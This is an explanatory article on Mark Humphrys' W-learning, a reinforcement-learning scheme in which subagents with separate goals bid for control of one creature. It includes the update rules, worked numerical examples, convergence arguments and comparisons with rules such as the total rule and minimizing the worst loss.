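# W-learning: Mark Humphrys' scheme for choosing among competing reinforcement-learning subagents

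## Several goals in one body: the problem and the learning method behind W-learning

W-learning is a method for deciding which of several goals controls a single body, whether a simulated animal or a robot. Mark Humphrys developed it at the University of Cambridge in the mid-1990s. Each goal belongs to a subagent, a complete learner with its own senses and rewards. At every time step, each subagent proposes an action, and the body carries out only one. Each subagent learns how much it loses in a given situation when the body follows another subagent's proposal, and the subagent with the most to lose tends to get control in that situation.

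Humphrys introduced the scheme in *W-learning*, a Cambridge Computer Laboratory technical report from April 1995. He compared it with rival methods in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for the September 1996 conference on Simulation of Adaptive Behavior (SAB). His doctoral thesis has the same title as the conference paper and exists in two versions, the original from August 1996 and an expanded one from June 1997. Humphrys calls the subagents "agents" and the body they share the "creature".

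### Action selection

An animal has to eat and also avoid predators, but it isn't watching for them while its head is down in the food. Neither goal is ever finished, since the animal will get hungry again and there will be other predators. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call the problem of choosing which goal to act on at a given moment "action selection". Humphrys adopted the term for robots and simulated animals in *Towards self-organising action selection*.

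Humphrys used the term "action selection" strictly. Finding a route to food is a problem with one goal, however long the route, so it doesn't count. Deciding whether to stay on the route when a predator comes into view does. In *Related work*, a chapter of the expanded thesis, Humphrys calls these the "Q-problem" and the "W-problem", and complains that many earlier schemes mix them together. Action selection also differs from tasks that a designer can divide into stages, where a robot completes one subtask before starting the next. Most work on learning with several modules dealt with such stages or relied on a designer to divide up the task. In action selection, the goals run in parallel and interrupt each other, and the creature can usually satisfy each of them only in part.

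A fixed ranking of goals does not solve this. If feeding always outranks cleaning, the creature never cleans itself. Ranking by current need can also fail, as in an example Humphrys takes from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. An animal is hungry and thirsty, with food only in the north and water only in the south. It walks north and eats until its hunger drops just below its thirst, then leaves for the south and is starving again before it arrives. A sensible choice has to depend on both what the animal needs and what is within reach.

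Ethologists had many models of how drives of different strengths compete, but Humphrys found most of them too vague to program. The models that did run as programs typically scored each action with a weighted sum of various quantities, and the designer adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. Humphrys proposed that such scores might come automatically from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error.

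### Q-learning

Humphrys used Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls coming to it from an interest in animal learning. Mathematicians already knew how to calculate the best course of action when they knew all the rules of a problem in advance. Watkins asked what a small animal could do if it lived inside such a problem without knowing the rules and met it one situation at a time.

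At each time step, the learner observes a state x, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r (often zero) and enters a new state y. The theory assumes that the probabilities of each reward and each new state depend only on x and a, not on earlier events. A world with this property is called a Markov decision process.

The learner tries to maximise its total discounted reward,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

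where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Humphrys used γ = 0.6 in his thesis experiments, so that a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.216 now, which makes for a fairly short-sighted creature.

For every pair of state and action the learner keeps an estimate Q(x,a), its Q-value: the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state x and acts well from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate for the action just taken:

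Q(x,a) ← (1 − α) Q(x,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(y,b) ]

The term max Q(y,b) is the highest Q-value among the actions b available in the new state y. The bracketed expression adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of y, giving a new sample of what the action was worth. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward that sample.

Watkins used the example of an animal on its way to a waterhole. Suppose drinking brings a reward of 10 and ends the trip, γ is 0.6 and α is 0.5. The animal has already learned that drinking at the water's edge is worth 10, but one step back, its estimate for walking forward is still only 2. It walks forward and reaches the edge, with no reward for the step. The bracketed term in the update is 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the new estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. More visits bring this estimate close to 6, and the estimate for the step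 before it rises toward 3.6. In this way value spreads backward along the route, although the animal keeps no record of the route and cannot predict where any action will take it.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the true optimal values. Their proof requires a separate table entry for every state and action, bounded rewards, every action being tried infinitely often in every state, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. Humphrys used the rates 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which satisfy the last condition and make each table entry an average of its samples. Once the estimates have converged, the learner does best by always taking the action with the highest Q-value. These conditions are hard to meet. A creature with many senses has too many states for a table, and Humphrys' simulated creatures sensed the direction of food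 but not its distance, so two different situations could look identical to them. He accepted that his worlds were only approximately Markov, and noted that the right action usually has the highest Q-value long before the values converge.

A lone Q-learner uses its Q-values only to rank its actions, so their sizes don't matter once it knows which action is best. Humphrys started from the observation that a creature with several goals needs those sizes, because they measure how strongly each subagent favors an action as well as which action it favors. For a subagent that avoids predators, all actions have nearly the same Q-value while no predator is near, and it loses almost nothing if the creature does something else. When a predator appears, the values spread apart.

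The same arithmetic applies to Minsky's hungry and thirsty animal. Suppose a drink is worth 1 and γ is again 0.6. With water in reach, drinking now is worth 1 and drinking one step later is worth 0.6, so waiting a step reduces the value by 0.4. If the water is one step further away, the two values are 0.6 and 0.36, a difference of only 0.24. The animal is equally thirsty in both cases, and the best action in both is to go for the water, but it loses more by waiting when the water is close. Humphrys argues that this is enough to keep an animal at its food until it has nearly finished, provided that the rewards for food and water are of comparable size.

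### Subagents and a switch

Each subagent in Humphrys' design is a full Q-learner, with its own reward function and its own table of Q-values, and could control the body by itself. For the feeding creature, Humphrys simulated a grid with a nest, scattered food and wandering predators, and gave the creature three subagents. One gets a reward when the creature picks up food, another when it arrives at the nest, and the third when it escapes a predator. The same step can therefore give one subagent a reward and the other two nothing. Each subagent also senses only what is relevant to its own reward, so the nest-seeker senses the direction of the nest but not food or predators.

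At each time step the creature observes its state, and every subagent proposes the action with its highest Q-value, along with a W-value, a number for how strongly it bids for control. A switch selects the subagent with the largest W-value, and the creature performs that subagent's action without blending in the others. Every subagent then observes the new state and receives its own reward. If the subagents share one set of possible actions, even those whose proposals lost can update their Q-values from that step, because Q-learning can learn from any action regardless of which subagent chose it. In the house-robot experiments, Humphrys picked the winners at random during this first phase of learning so that every subagent could learn the value of its own actions.

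Humphrys illustrates the result with two subagents and W-values picked by hand:

| Situation | "Food" proposes | "Hide" proposes | The creature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not carrying food | go to food, 10 | go to nest, 9 | goes to food |
| Carrying food | go to food, 5 | go to nest, 9 | goes to nest |

The creature explores until it finds food and then takes it home, as if following a plan, but it contains no such plan. "Hide" makes the same proposal with the same strength all the time, and wins only when "Food" has less at stake. Humphrys considered a creature interesting only if its subagents divided the states between them in some such way, because a creature in which one subagent won everywhere would behave just like that subagent.

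Much of this comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built robots in layers. As Humphrys describes the design, the bottom layer is a complete working robot that does something simple, such as avoiding obstacles, and the next layer adds another behaviour, for example searching for food. Each layer has its own path from sensing to acting. A higher layer can replace the output of a lower one, and when the higher layer is idle, the lower one takes over. Humphrys kept the separate paths but dropped the ranking, so the layers compete as peers. Brooks' arrangement is then a special case in which some subagents always win when they compete.

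The word "agent" comes from Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986), where it means a part of a mind that acts without waiting for a higher level to call it. Humphrys acknowledged this source in the subtitle of a shorter account, *W-learning: A simple RL-based Society of Mind*. He named Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium as an older precursor of the contest between agents. In Pandemonium, "demons" shriek for attention and the loudest wins. Selfridge's demons recognised patterns such as letters, so a demon could shriek in proportion to how well the input matched its letter. A goal has no such template, so Humphrys wanted to use Q-values to set the loudness.

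### A trained switch and a global reward

The closest existing system was hierarchical Q-learning, which Long-Ji Lin proposed in 1993. Lin also used a collection of Q-learners, each trained on part of a problem, but the switch that chooses among them is itself a Q-learner. It learns values Q(x,i), where i is the subagent to put in charge in state x, from a global reward, a single score for the behaviour of the whole creature. This is easier than learning Q(x,a) from scratch because the subagents have already learned sensible actions. Lin intended the method for subtasks that add up to one larger task, but Humphrys saw that it would also work for goals that merely interfere with each other, and used it as one of the methods he aimed to outperform.

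Humphrys' test case was an imaginary house robot that vacuums dirt, returns to a plug to recharge, puts out fires, follows strangers and keeps out of the family's way. Under the global reward he wrote, the robot gains 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It loses 1 point for obstructing a family member and 0.1 for every step on which a stranger is in the house unseen, with further deductions while a fire burns. Such a list is harder to get right than it looks, and under one earlier version the robot's best strategy was to jump in and out of the plug non-stop.

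The personal rewards did not have this problem. The dirt subagent gets 1 for picking up dirt and 0 otherwise, and any other pair of numbers would teach it the same behaviour as long as the first was larger. Humphrys noticed that Lin's switch had in effect learned rules for the house such as putting the dirt subagent in charge when dirt is visible, because that subagent can then contribute well to the global score. The dirt subagent's own Q-values already contained nearly the same information. Humphrys therefore had each subagent send a number with its action, so that the switch only has to find the largest number, whereas Lin's subagents send only an action and rely on a complicated switch.

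Comparing numbers is also more practical. Lin's switch needs the full state as input, which for the house robot is about 1.2 million combinations of sensor readings, and it has more to learn with each added subagent. A switch that compares numbers has nothing to learn, so a designer can add subagents freely, and useless ones never win. Humphrys also wanted a scheme that could plausibly organise itself in a growing young animal, without what he called an "all-knowing homunculus" in its head to judge how the whole creature was doing.

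Humphrys still used a global reward for the house robot, to set the sizes of the subagents' own rewards. Multiplying a subagent's rewards by ten doesn't change how it behaves alone, but it multiplies the differences between its Q-values by ten, and so its strength in the contest. The reward for a clean floor therefore has to be weighed against the reward for an extinguished fire. Humphrys used a genetic algorithm, a search program that breeds better settings from the best ones found so far, and judged each setting by the same global score that had trained Lin's switch. The subagents never received that score while they learned or acted. Humphrys suggested that other applications might not need an explicit score, because settings could be selected by survival in the environment, as in some artificial-life research of the time.

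## How a subagent learns its bid and how the contest ends

The switch only picks the largest W-value, so its choice depends on how each subagent sets its own. Humphrys wanted W-values that depend on the other subagents in the creature, because a subagent without control gets an action that suits some rival, and that action may suit it too. The predator-avoider, for example, may have a great deal at stake and still need no control, because the nest-seeker is already taking the creature in a safe direction. The gap between a subagent's best and worst Q-values in the current state would overstate its need for control unless the rival's action happened to be the worst one for it.

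Humphrys had each subagent base its W-value on an estimate of a definite quantity, its loss, which is what it expected from its own proposal minus what it got when the creature followed another subagent's. Two simple rules for adjusting W-values fail. If every subagent without control keeps raising its W-value, the values climb without limit. If the subagent in control keeps lowering its own, it soon loses control, and the values go up and down forever.

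### One time step

Call the subagent with the highest W-value in state x the leader, k. The creature performs the leader's proposal aₖ and arrives in a new state y. Every other subagent i, which had proposed aᵢ and now receives its own reward rᵢ, then updates Wᵢ(x), its W-value for state x:

Wᵢ(x) ← (1 − α) Wᵢ(x) + α [ Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(y,b)) ]

The square bracket holds one sample of the loss. Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) is what the subagent expected from its own proposal, and the round bracket is what it got from the leader's action. The round bracket is the same sum as in Q-learning. The learning rate α again takes the values 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so the W-value is an average of the samples.

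In the earlier example of the animal near the waterhole, a drink is worth 10 and γ = 0.6. One step from the edge, the animal's state is worth 6 to the water subagent. If the leader makes the animal stand still, the next state is also worth 6, and the loss is 6 − 0.6 × 6 = 2.4. If the leader moves the animal a step further away, to a state worth 3.6, the loss is 6 − 0.6 × 3.6 = 3.84. If the leader's action happens to bring the animal to the edge, the loss is 6 − 0.6 × 10 = 0, so the water subagent has nothing to compete for.

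The update has no term for the leader or its action. The subagent needs only the two states, its own reward and Q-values, and the knowledge that the creature followed another proposal. The leader's action can even be one for which the subagent has no Q-value, because the action's effects show up in the reward rᵢ and the next state y. A subagent could learn Q-values for all such actions, but it would need an entry for every action in every state, whereas W-learning needs only one number per state. Learning Q-values from a rival's action also requires knowing which action it was, and Humphrys concedes in the 1995 report that this compromises the local design somewhat.

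In Q-learning, the average difference between expected and actual reward shrinks to zero. In W-learning it usually settles at a positive number, because a subagent compares the reward it expected from its own action with the result of another subagent's action. The difference can also be negative, as in Humphrys' foraging simulation. Once the creature is carrying food, its food subagent can earn nothing more until the creature has been to the nest, which that subagent cannot sense. The nest-seeker's action then serves the food subagent better than its own proposal, so its W-value falls below zero and it drops out of the contest.

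Loss samples are unreliable while the Q-values are still inaccurate, so for the forager, Humphrys multiplied each sample by (1 − α_Q)³, where α_Q is the current learning rate for the Q-value of the subagent's proposal. As α_Q falls, this factor rises from 0 when α_Q is 1 to 0.125 when it is 0.5 and 0.73 when it is 0.1.

### Why the leader keeps its bid

The leader's own expected loss is zero, because the creature does what it proposed. If it used the same update, its bid would sink toward zero while the other bids rose toward their owners' losses, and one of them would soon overtake it. The same would then happen to the new leader, and the contest would never end. Adding up losses instead of averaging them wouldn't help, because the leader's total would stay constant and any subagent with a positive loss would eventually exceed it. Humphrys therefore exempted the leader from the update. It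 keeps the bid that gave it the lead until another subagent outbids it.

The exemption also means that nothing corrects a leader whose bid is too high. A subagent whose W-value starts at a large random number could win immediately, and its W-value might never come down. Humphrys prevented this by starting all W-values at or below zero. The first update uses a learning rate of 1, so it completely replaces the starting value.

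An unlucky sample can do the same damage later. Suppose a rival's action usually costs a subagent 0.1 but costs it 2 on the first occasion. The subagent takes the lead with a bid of 2, and its average never gets the chance to fall. For this Humphrys proposed choosing the leader at random at first, with better odds for higher bids:

P(k leads) = e^(Wₖ(x)/T) / Σᵢ e^(Wᵢ(x)/T)

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. With bids of 0.4 and 0.1, the higher one wins 57% of the time at T = 1 and 99.8% of the time at T = 0.05. The designer lowers T gradually so that each subagent loses several times before the highest bid wins permanently, and the starting values no longer matter.

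The random phase has its own drawback, because a subagent's average then mixes its losses under different leaders. If the choice stays fully random, the W-value becomes the average loss over all rivals, which Humphrys admits isn't the loss any actual leader causes. Old samples also lose weight slowly. After a hundred losses under earlier leaders, a subagent needs another hundred under the present one before the two sets count equally.

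### A walk through the losses

To show that such a contest can end, Humphrys first left out the learning and treated the expected losses in one state as given. The loss to subagent i when subagent k leads is written dₖᵢ. These losses form a square matrix with a column for each leader, a row for each subagent that bears the loss, and zeros on the diagonal.

The "walk" starts with any subagent as leader, with a bid of 0. Every other subagent sets its bid to its loss in the leader's column. If the highest of these bids exceeds the leader's, the subagent that made it becomes the leader and keeps that bid, while the others reset theirs to their losses in the new leader's column. The walk stops when no bid exceeds the leader's.

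The contest must end because each new leader takes over with a higher bid than the previous leader's. That bid is the largest entry in the replaced leader's column, so a subagent that lost the lead twice would lose it to the same bid both times. This is impossible because the winning bids strictly increase. With n subagents, the lead can therefore change at most n times.

The result can depend on the starting point, as in an example from the thesis with three subagents:

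| Loss borne by | A1 leads | A2 leads | A3 leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A2 leads first, A1 loses 3 and takes over. No subagent loses anything under A1, so A1 wins. If A3 leads first, A2 loses 9 and takes over with a bid of 9. A1 then loses 3, which is too little to overtake A2, so A2 wins. A1 keeps losing 3 under A2, although no subagent would lose anything if A1 led.

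A2 wins here because of a loss that only A3 can cause, and A3 is no longer a serious contender. Humphrys describes the winner as the subagent that would suffer the most if it did not win, but A2 would lose nothing if A1 had control. The walk guarantees only that the winner's bid is at least as large as any loss the winner causes another subagent.

A creature that knew the whole matrix could avoid this mistake, for example with the smallest-worst-loss rule, which picks the action whose worst-hit subagent loses least. Humphrys considered learning the whole matrix from experience impractical, because every subagent would have to lead in every state long enough to measure the others' losses. With eight subagents, the matrix would also need 56 numbers per state, while W-learning stores eight.

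W-learning follows the same walk but uses averages of sampled losses instead of known losses. The convergence argument in the 1995 report assumes that the Q-values have settled, so each subagent always makes the same proposal in a given state. While one subagent leads, the others sample their losses from fixed probability distributions, and their averages approach the expected losses in the leader's column. When an average passes the leader's bid, the lead changes and the averages start moving toward the values in another column. The argument also requires that subagents can tell all the states apart, that no expected loss is negative, and that no two are equal. The subagent that overtakes the leader may not be the one with the largest loss, so Humphrys counts matrix entries instead of columns and gets a looser limit of n² steps.

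Humphrys calls this a "sketch proof". It assumes that each new leader's bid equals its expected loss, whereas a real leader's bid is an average of the samples it had collected when it took over. In the report, Humphrys expects the effect of unrepresentative samples to disappear with enough experience. He is less optimistic in the thesis, because a leader that took over because of one bad sample gets no further updates, so the contest still ends but may have the wrong winner.

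### Settling the contest in one time step

When the subagents share their actions, they don't need to sample their losses. Subagent i already has a Q-value for the leader's proposal and can calculate the loss directly:

Wᵢ = Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x,aₖ)

Negotiated W-learning uses this formula to complete the whole walk before the creature moves. It picks a first leader at random, computes everyone's loss, changes the leader if some loss exceeds the leader's bid, and repeats until none does. Humphrys gives an example with four subagents, each of which proposes the action with its own number:

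| Q-values | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

Suppose A4 leads first. Under action 4, A1 and A2 each lose only 0.01, but A3 loses 0.5, so A3 takes over with a bid of 0.5. Under action 3, each of the others loses 0.3, which is less than A3's bid, so A3 keeps the lead and the creature performs action 3. A1 and A2 could each make the other lose 1, the largest possible loss, but neither has led, so that loss doesn't affect the result. Humphrys considers this an advantage of the walk over a rule that always gives control to the subagent that could lose most, because there is no point in guarding against something that isn't going to happen.

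The winner can, however, depend on which subagent is drawn to lead first. If A1 leads first, A2 takes over with a bid of 1. A1's loss is also 1, which is not enough to regain the lead, so A1 gets nothing. Since Negotiated W-learning draws a new first leader at every time step, the creature may act differently when it meets the same situation again. Ordinary W-learning can also have several possible winners, but it settles on one of them.

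In Negotiated W-learning, despite the name, subagents learn only their Q-values. The W-values exist only during the contest, so they take up no permanent memory and need no relearning when a subagent joins or leaves.

### Bids for situations that look alike

In the house robot, the fire subagent senses smoke but not dirt. It can learn its Q-values in this subspace, but a W-value learned there mixes situations in which its rivals take quite different actions. Suppose there is smoke in direction 5. When the dirt subagent's action is taken, the fire subagent loses almost nothing if the nearest dirt is in the same direction, but it loses a lot if the dirt is in the opposite direction. The fire subagent cannot tell these situations apart, so it makes the same bid in both.

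For example, if the dirt lies the opposite way in a quarter of the subagent's samples, and it loses 0.8 in each of those and nothing in the rest, its bid is 0.2. That is more than it needs when the dirt lies the same way, but too little when the dirt lies the other way, where the dirt subagent could win with a bid of 0.3. The convergence argument doesn't cover this case either, because Humphrys' formula for the average assumes that the proportions in it stay fixed. They depend on which subagent leads in each full state, so they can change whenever a leader does.

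W-values for the full state avoid the averaging but need far more memory. With eight subagents and about 1.2 million states, the house robot would need about 9.6 million W-values. Humphrys approximated them with neural networks, but a network that learns about one state also changes its estimates for others, so a leader's bid drifts even when it isn't updated directly. He let randomly chosen subagents lead for 30,000 steps and then trained the networks on the recorded losses, which brought back the averaging over all rivals.

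Negotiated W-learning avoids both problems when all subagents share the same actions. Each subagent observes its own part of the current situation and calculates a bid for that occasion only. The fire subagent still can't sense the dirt, but it can calculate how much it would lose if the dirt subagent's proposed action were taken.

### The assumption of future control

In the loss formula, the term γ max Qᵢ(y,b) values the new state as if the subagent will have control from the next step on. Better sensing does not fix this weakness, and the Q-values in Negotiated W-learning contain the same assumption.

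Suppose a food subagent can get a one-time reward of 1 by picking up the last piece of food, but the leader makes the creature stand still instead. The food is still there one step later, so the subagent's loss is 1 − γ, which is 0.4 at γ = 0.6 and 0.1 at γ = 0.9. This is correct for a one-step delay, but the loss would be 0.92 or 0.41 for a five-step delay, and 1 if the subagent never got the food. Its bid stays at 0.4 or 0.1 however long the leader keeps the creature still.

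This can give control to the wrong subagent. Suppose the leader is a rest subagent that receives 0.2 for every step on which the creature stands still. At γ = 0.9 its expected total is 2, and one step of activity reduces that by 0.2. It therefore bids 0.2 against the food subagent's 0.1 and wins at every step. The creature stays beside the food forever, giving up a reward of 1 to avoid a single loss of 0.2. At γ = 0.6, the food subagent would bid 0.4 and win. A higher discount factor, which is supposed to make a creature more far-sighted, therefore makes it worse at collecting a reward that will still be available later.

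The formula works better in emergencies. If the food were about to disappear, the next state would be worth 0 to the food subagent and its bid would be 1. Humphrys relies on this when he treats a very large gap between Q-values as a sign that the subagent cannot easily return to its present state. A small gap is less informative, because it means that the subagent could recover if it soon got control, which may never happen.

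Two papers from 2003 dealt with the same assumption in systems that add up Q-values. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a design in which each subagent reports its Q-values and the creature takes the action with the highest total. They found that the creature's overall behavior is suboptimal if the subagents use Q-learning, and optimal if they use another learning rule, Sarsa. The other paper, by Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, introduced a method called GM-Sarsa. According to Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, the two methods are equivalent, and both papers traced the trouble to the same source. Q-learning assumes that the creature will follow the subagent's own best policy from the next step on, but a subagent that shares a body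 doesn't control what happens next. Sarsa learns from what the creature actually does:

Q(x,a) ← (1 − α) Q(x,a) + α [ r + γ Q(y,b) ]

Here b is the action that the creature takes in the new state, whichever subagent it suits. In the example with food and rest at γ = 0.9, the settled Q-learning values are:

| Q-values | Stand still | Pick up food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food subagent | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rest subagent | 2 | 1.8 |
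| Total | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The creature stands still because the food subagent's value for doing so, 0.9, is calculated as if the creature will pick up the food at the next step. At the next step the totals are the same, so the creature stands still again and ends up with a total of 2 instead of 2.8. With Sarsa, the food subagent's value for standing still falls toward 0 while the creature keeps resting. Once that value drops below 0.8, picking up the food has the higher total.

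Adding Q-values, like W-learning, requires the subagents' rewards to be on comparable scales. Simpkins and Isbell tested GM-Sarsa on a simulated rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf. When they multiplied the rewards for avoiding the wolf by ten, the rabbit's performance settled at a lower level.

Sarsa would also correct the W-value in this example. While the creature kept resting, the food subagent's estimated loss would rise toward 1 and overtake the rest subagent's 0.2. But Sarsa's Q-values depend on which subagents control the states that follow, so a change of leader in one state could alter the bids in many others. A subagent could no longer learn its Q-values once and keep them through every later contest, and the convergence argument's assumption that the Q-values have settled would no longer hold.

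## The agent that results, compared with other ways of combining subagents

When subagents share the same set of actions, the creature can look up what every action is worth to every subagent. It can then use a rule to choose an action from those values, without a contest between subagents. Humphrys compares four such rules. Below, a is any action open to the creature in state x, and aᵢ is the action subagent i would choose for itself.

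| Rule | The creature takes the action with |
| --- | --- |
| W=Q | the highest maxᵢ Qᵢ(x,a) |
| Smallest worst loss | the lowest maxᵢ [Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x,a)] |
| Greatest total happiness | the highest Σᵢ Qᵢ(x,a) |
| Least total loss | the lowest Σᵢ [Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x,a)] |

The last two always pick the same action. The total loss from an action a is Σᵢ Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − Σᵢ Qᵢ(x,a). The first sum adds up what the subagents would get from their own favourite actions, so it is the same for every a. The action that makes the second sum largest therefore makes the total loss smallest, so the two are a single "total rule".

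The total rule and the smallest-worst-loss rule give different results in the four-subagent example used to illustrate Negotiated W-learning. A1 and A2 rate action 4 at 0.99, just below their own favourites, but A3 rates it at only 0.5.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total Q-value | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.48 |
| Total loss | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
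| Worst loss | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The total rule picks action 4 and the smallest-worst-loss rule picks action 3. Humphrys points out in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* that, under the latter rule, one subagent losing 0.5 counts for more than three losing 0.3 each. W=Q cannot decide, since every subagent rates its own favourite action at 1.

Both the total rule and the smallest-worst-loss rule can also choose an action that no subagent proposed. Suppose two subagents rate three actions at 1, 0, 0.9 and at 0, 1, 0.9. Each would lose only 0.1 with the third action, but neither proposes it, so under W-learning one of them loses 1. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* against W-learning and every other rule that gives one subagent complete control. The objection doesn't apply to the smallest-worst-loss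 rule, but that rule requires the subagents to share a set of actions. Otherwise, the leader would have to try out its second and third choices while the others observed their losses, which Humphrys thought impractical. He also didn't want a creature that always compromised, because it would never finish anything.

### Small diversions

W=Q is the simplest of the rules, and Humphrys, in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)*, asks whether W-learning is worth the extra trouble. His answer uses two subagents and two states that mirror each other:

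| Q-values | State x, action 1 | State x, action 2 | State y, action 1 | State y, action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subagent 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Subagent 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

In state x, W=Q compares the subagents' Q-values, 1.1 and 0.9, and takes action 1, which gives subagent 2 a value of 0. W-learning instead compares what each subagent would lose if the other's action were taken. Subagent 2 would lose 0.9 and subagent 1 only 0.1, so the creature takes action 2, for a total of 1.9 instead of 1.1. The creature makes a small diversion from one goal to achieve another on the way, which ethologists call opportunism.

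A designer could repair W=Q in state x by raising subagent 2's rewards until its bid of 0.9 exceeded 1.1. But this would also raise its bid in state y, where it already wins when it should give way. If its rewards are multiplied by c, subagent 2 wins in state x only if 0.9c > 1.1, so c must be above 1.22. It gives way in state y only if 0.9 > 1.1c, so c must be below 0.82, and no value of c works in both states. Under W-learning the conditions are 0.9c > 0.1 and 0.9 > 0.1c, and any c between 1/9 and 9 satisfies both. Humphrys expected such pairs of states to be typical, because a subagent that needs the agent to change course for it in one state will interfere with another subagent in a different state.

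### One subagent against a majority

The total rule makes that diversion too. Humphrys' objection to it is that a majority can override a subagent at the one moment that matters to it:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value for A1 | 10 | 0 |
| Q-value for each of A2 to A7 | 3 | 5 |
| Total Q-value | 28 | 30 |
| Worst loss | 2 | 10 |

The total rule takes action 2 because six subagents gain 2 each, which outweighs A1's loss of all 10. Humphrys reads this gap of 10 as a sign that A1 could not recover. If the creature could return to this state two steps later, action 2 would still be worth 10γ² to A1, or 3.6 at γ = 0.6. Raising A1's rewards by a little over a fifth would reverse the choice, but it would also strengthen A1 in every other state.

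Humphrys suggests that losing A1 may even lower the total in the long run, because A1 can no longer contribute to it. I don't think the table supports this, since A1's Q-values already include its discounted future rewards.

If those values are accurate, action 2 is better for the total. The stronger objection, which comes later in the thesis, is that the total of 30 adds up futures that cannot all happen, because each subagent's value is based on the assumption that it will control future actions. The Sarsa values of Russell and Zimdars do not depend on that assumption, so with them the only reason to protect A1 would be to avoid abandoning any goal, even if that lowers the total.

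Humphrys also gives a case that favors the total rule:

| Q-values | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Action 4 has a total of 2.98 and every other action a total of 1. The smallest-worst-loss rule ranks all the actions equally, because under each one the worst-off subagent loses 1. W-learning can settle on action 3, with its total of 1. If A4 leads first, A3 loses 1 and takes over, and the other three then lose 1 each, which isn't enough to displace it. If A3 rated its favourite at 1.01, the smallest-worst-loss rule would also choose action 3, giving a total of 1.01 instead of action 4's 2.98.

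Humphrys replies that such states will be rare. He expects the subagents' crises to fall in different states, so that when one faces disaster, the others usually lose little if it takes control. Whether this is true depends on the creature's world, and he did not test it. He never ran the total rule, and he thought the house robot's world had too few states from which a subagent couldn't recover for a fair comparison.

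### Why loss and not level

The smallest-worst-loss rule resembles the maximin principle of the political philosopher John Rawls, which judges an arrangement by how well off its worst-off member is. Applied to subagents, maximin would choose the action with the highest minᵢ Qᵢ(x,a). Humphrys rejected this because a subagent with low Q-values for everything would control the creature.

Suppose one subagent rates two actions at 5 and 1, and another rates them at 0.10 and 0.11. Maximin chooses the second action because it raises the lowest value from 0.10 to 0.11, although the first subagent loses 4 for the other to gain 0.01. If the creature instead minimizes the largest loss, it chooses the first action, where the largest loss is 0.01 rather than 4. A subagent's value may be low whichever action is taken, but its loss measures how much control would change that value.

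Humphrys also had a different motive from Rawls, who was concerned for the worst off. Humphrys' subagents are "only parts of the mind", and he wanted each to be able to take over when it really needed to. He compares W=Q to anarchy, the total rule to brute majority rule, and W-learning to liberal democracy, in which one person's grievance can change the law for everyone. He disclaims any view on how people should govern themselves. W-learning is less democratic than this comparison suggests, since its subagents do not start with equal votes.

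### Reward size as power

Adding a constant to all of a subagent's rewards leaves its bids unchanged. A subagent that gets 1.5 for success and 1.1 otherwise bids the same as one that gets 0.4 and 0. The extra 1.1 arrives at every step whatever the creature does, so it adds 1.1/(1 − γ) to every Q-value and cancels out of every loss. Under W=Q it doesn't cancel, and at γ = 0.6 it would add 2.75 to every bid.

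Even in W-learning, multiplying a subagent's rewards by a constant changes its strength. For a subagent with two possible rewards, r for success and a smaller s otherwise, Humphrys proves that the loss is proportional to r − s when the state and the leader are fixed. Rewards of 8 and 5 therefore make a stronger subagent than 2 and 0, which make a stronger one than 10 and 9. The house robot had a wall-following subagent that did best standing still with a wall in sight. With a reward of 1 for that subagent and 0.001 for all the others, the robot would do almost nothing else.

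Dividing each subagent's losses by the spread of its Q-values would remove the effect of multiplying its rewards by a constant. Humphrys decided against this because it would leave the subagents unequal and fix their inequalities at whatever they happened to be. He wanted to adjust those inequalities, since some goals should matter more than others. A designer without a search program could adjust them by hand, raising a neglected subagent's reward until it won the one or two states it needed, and stopping before it won too many others.

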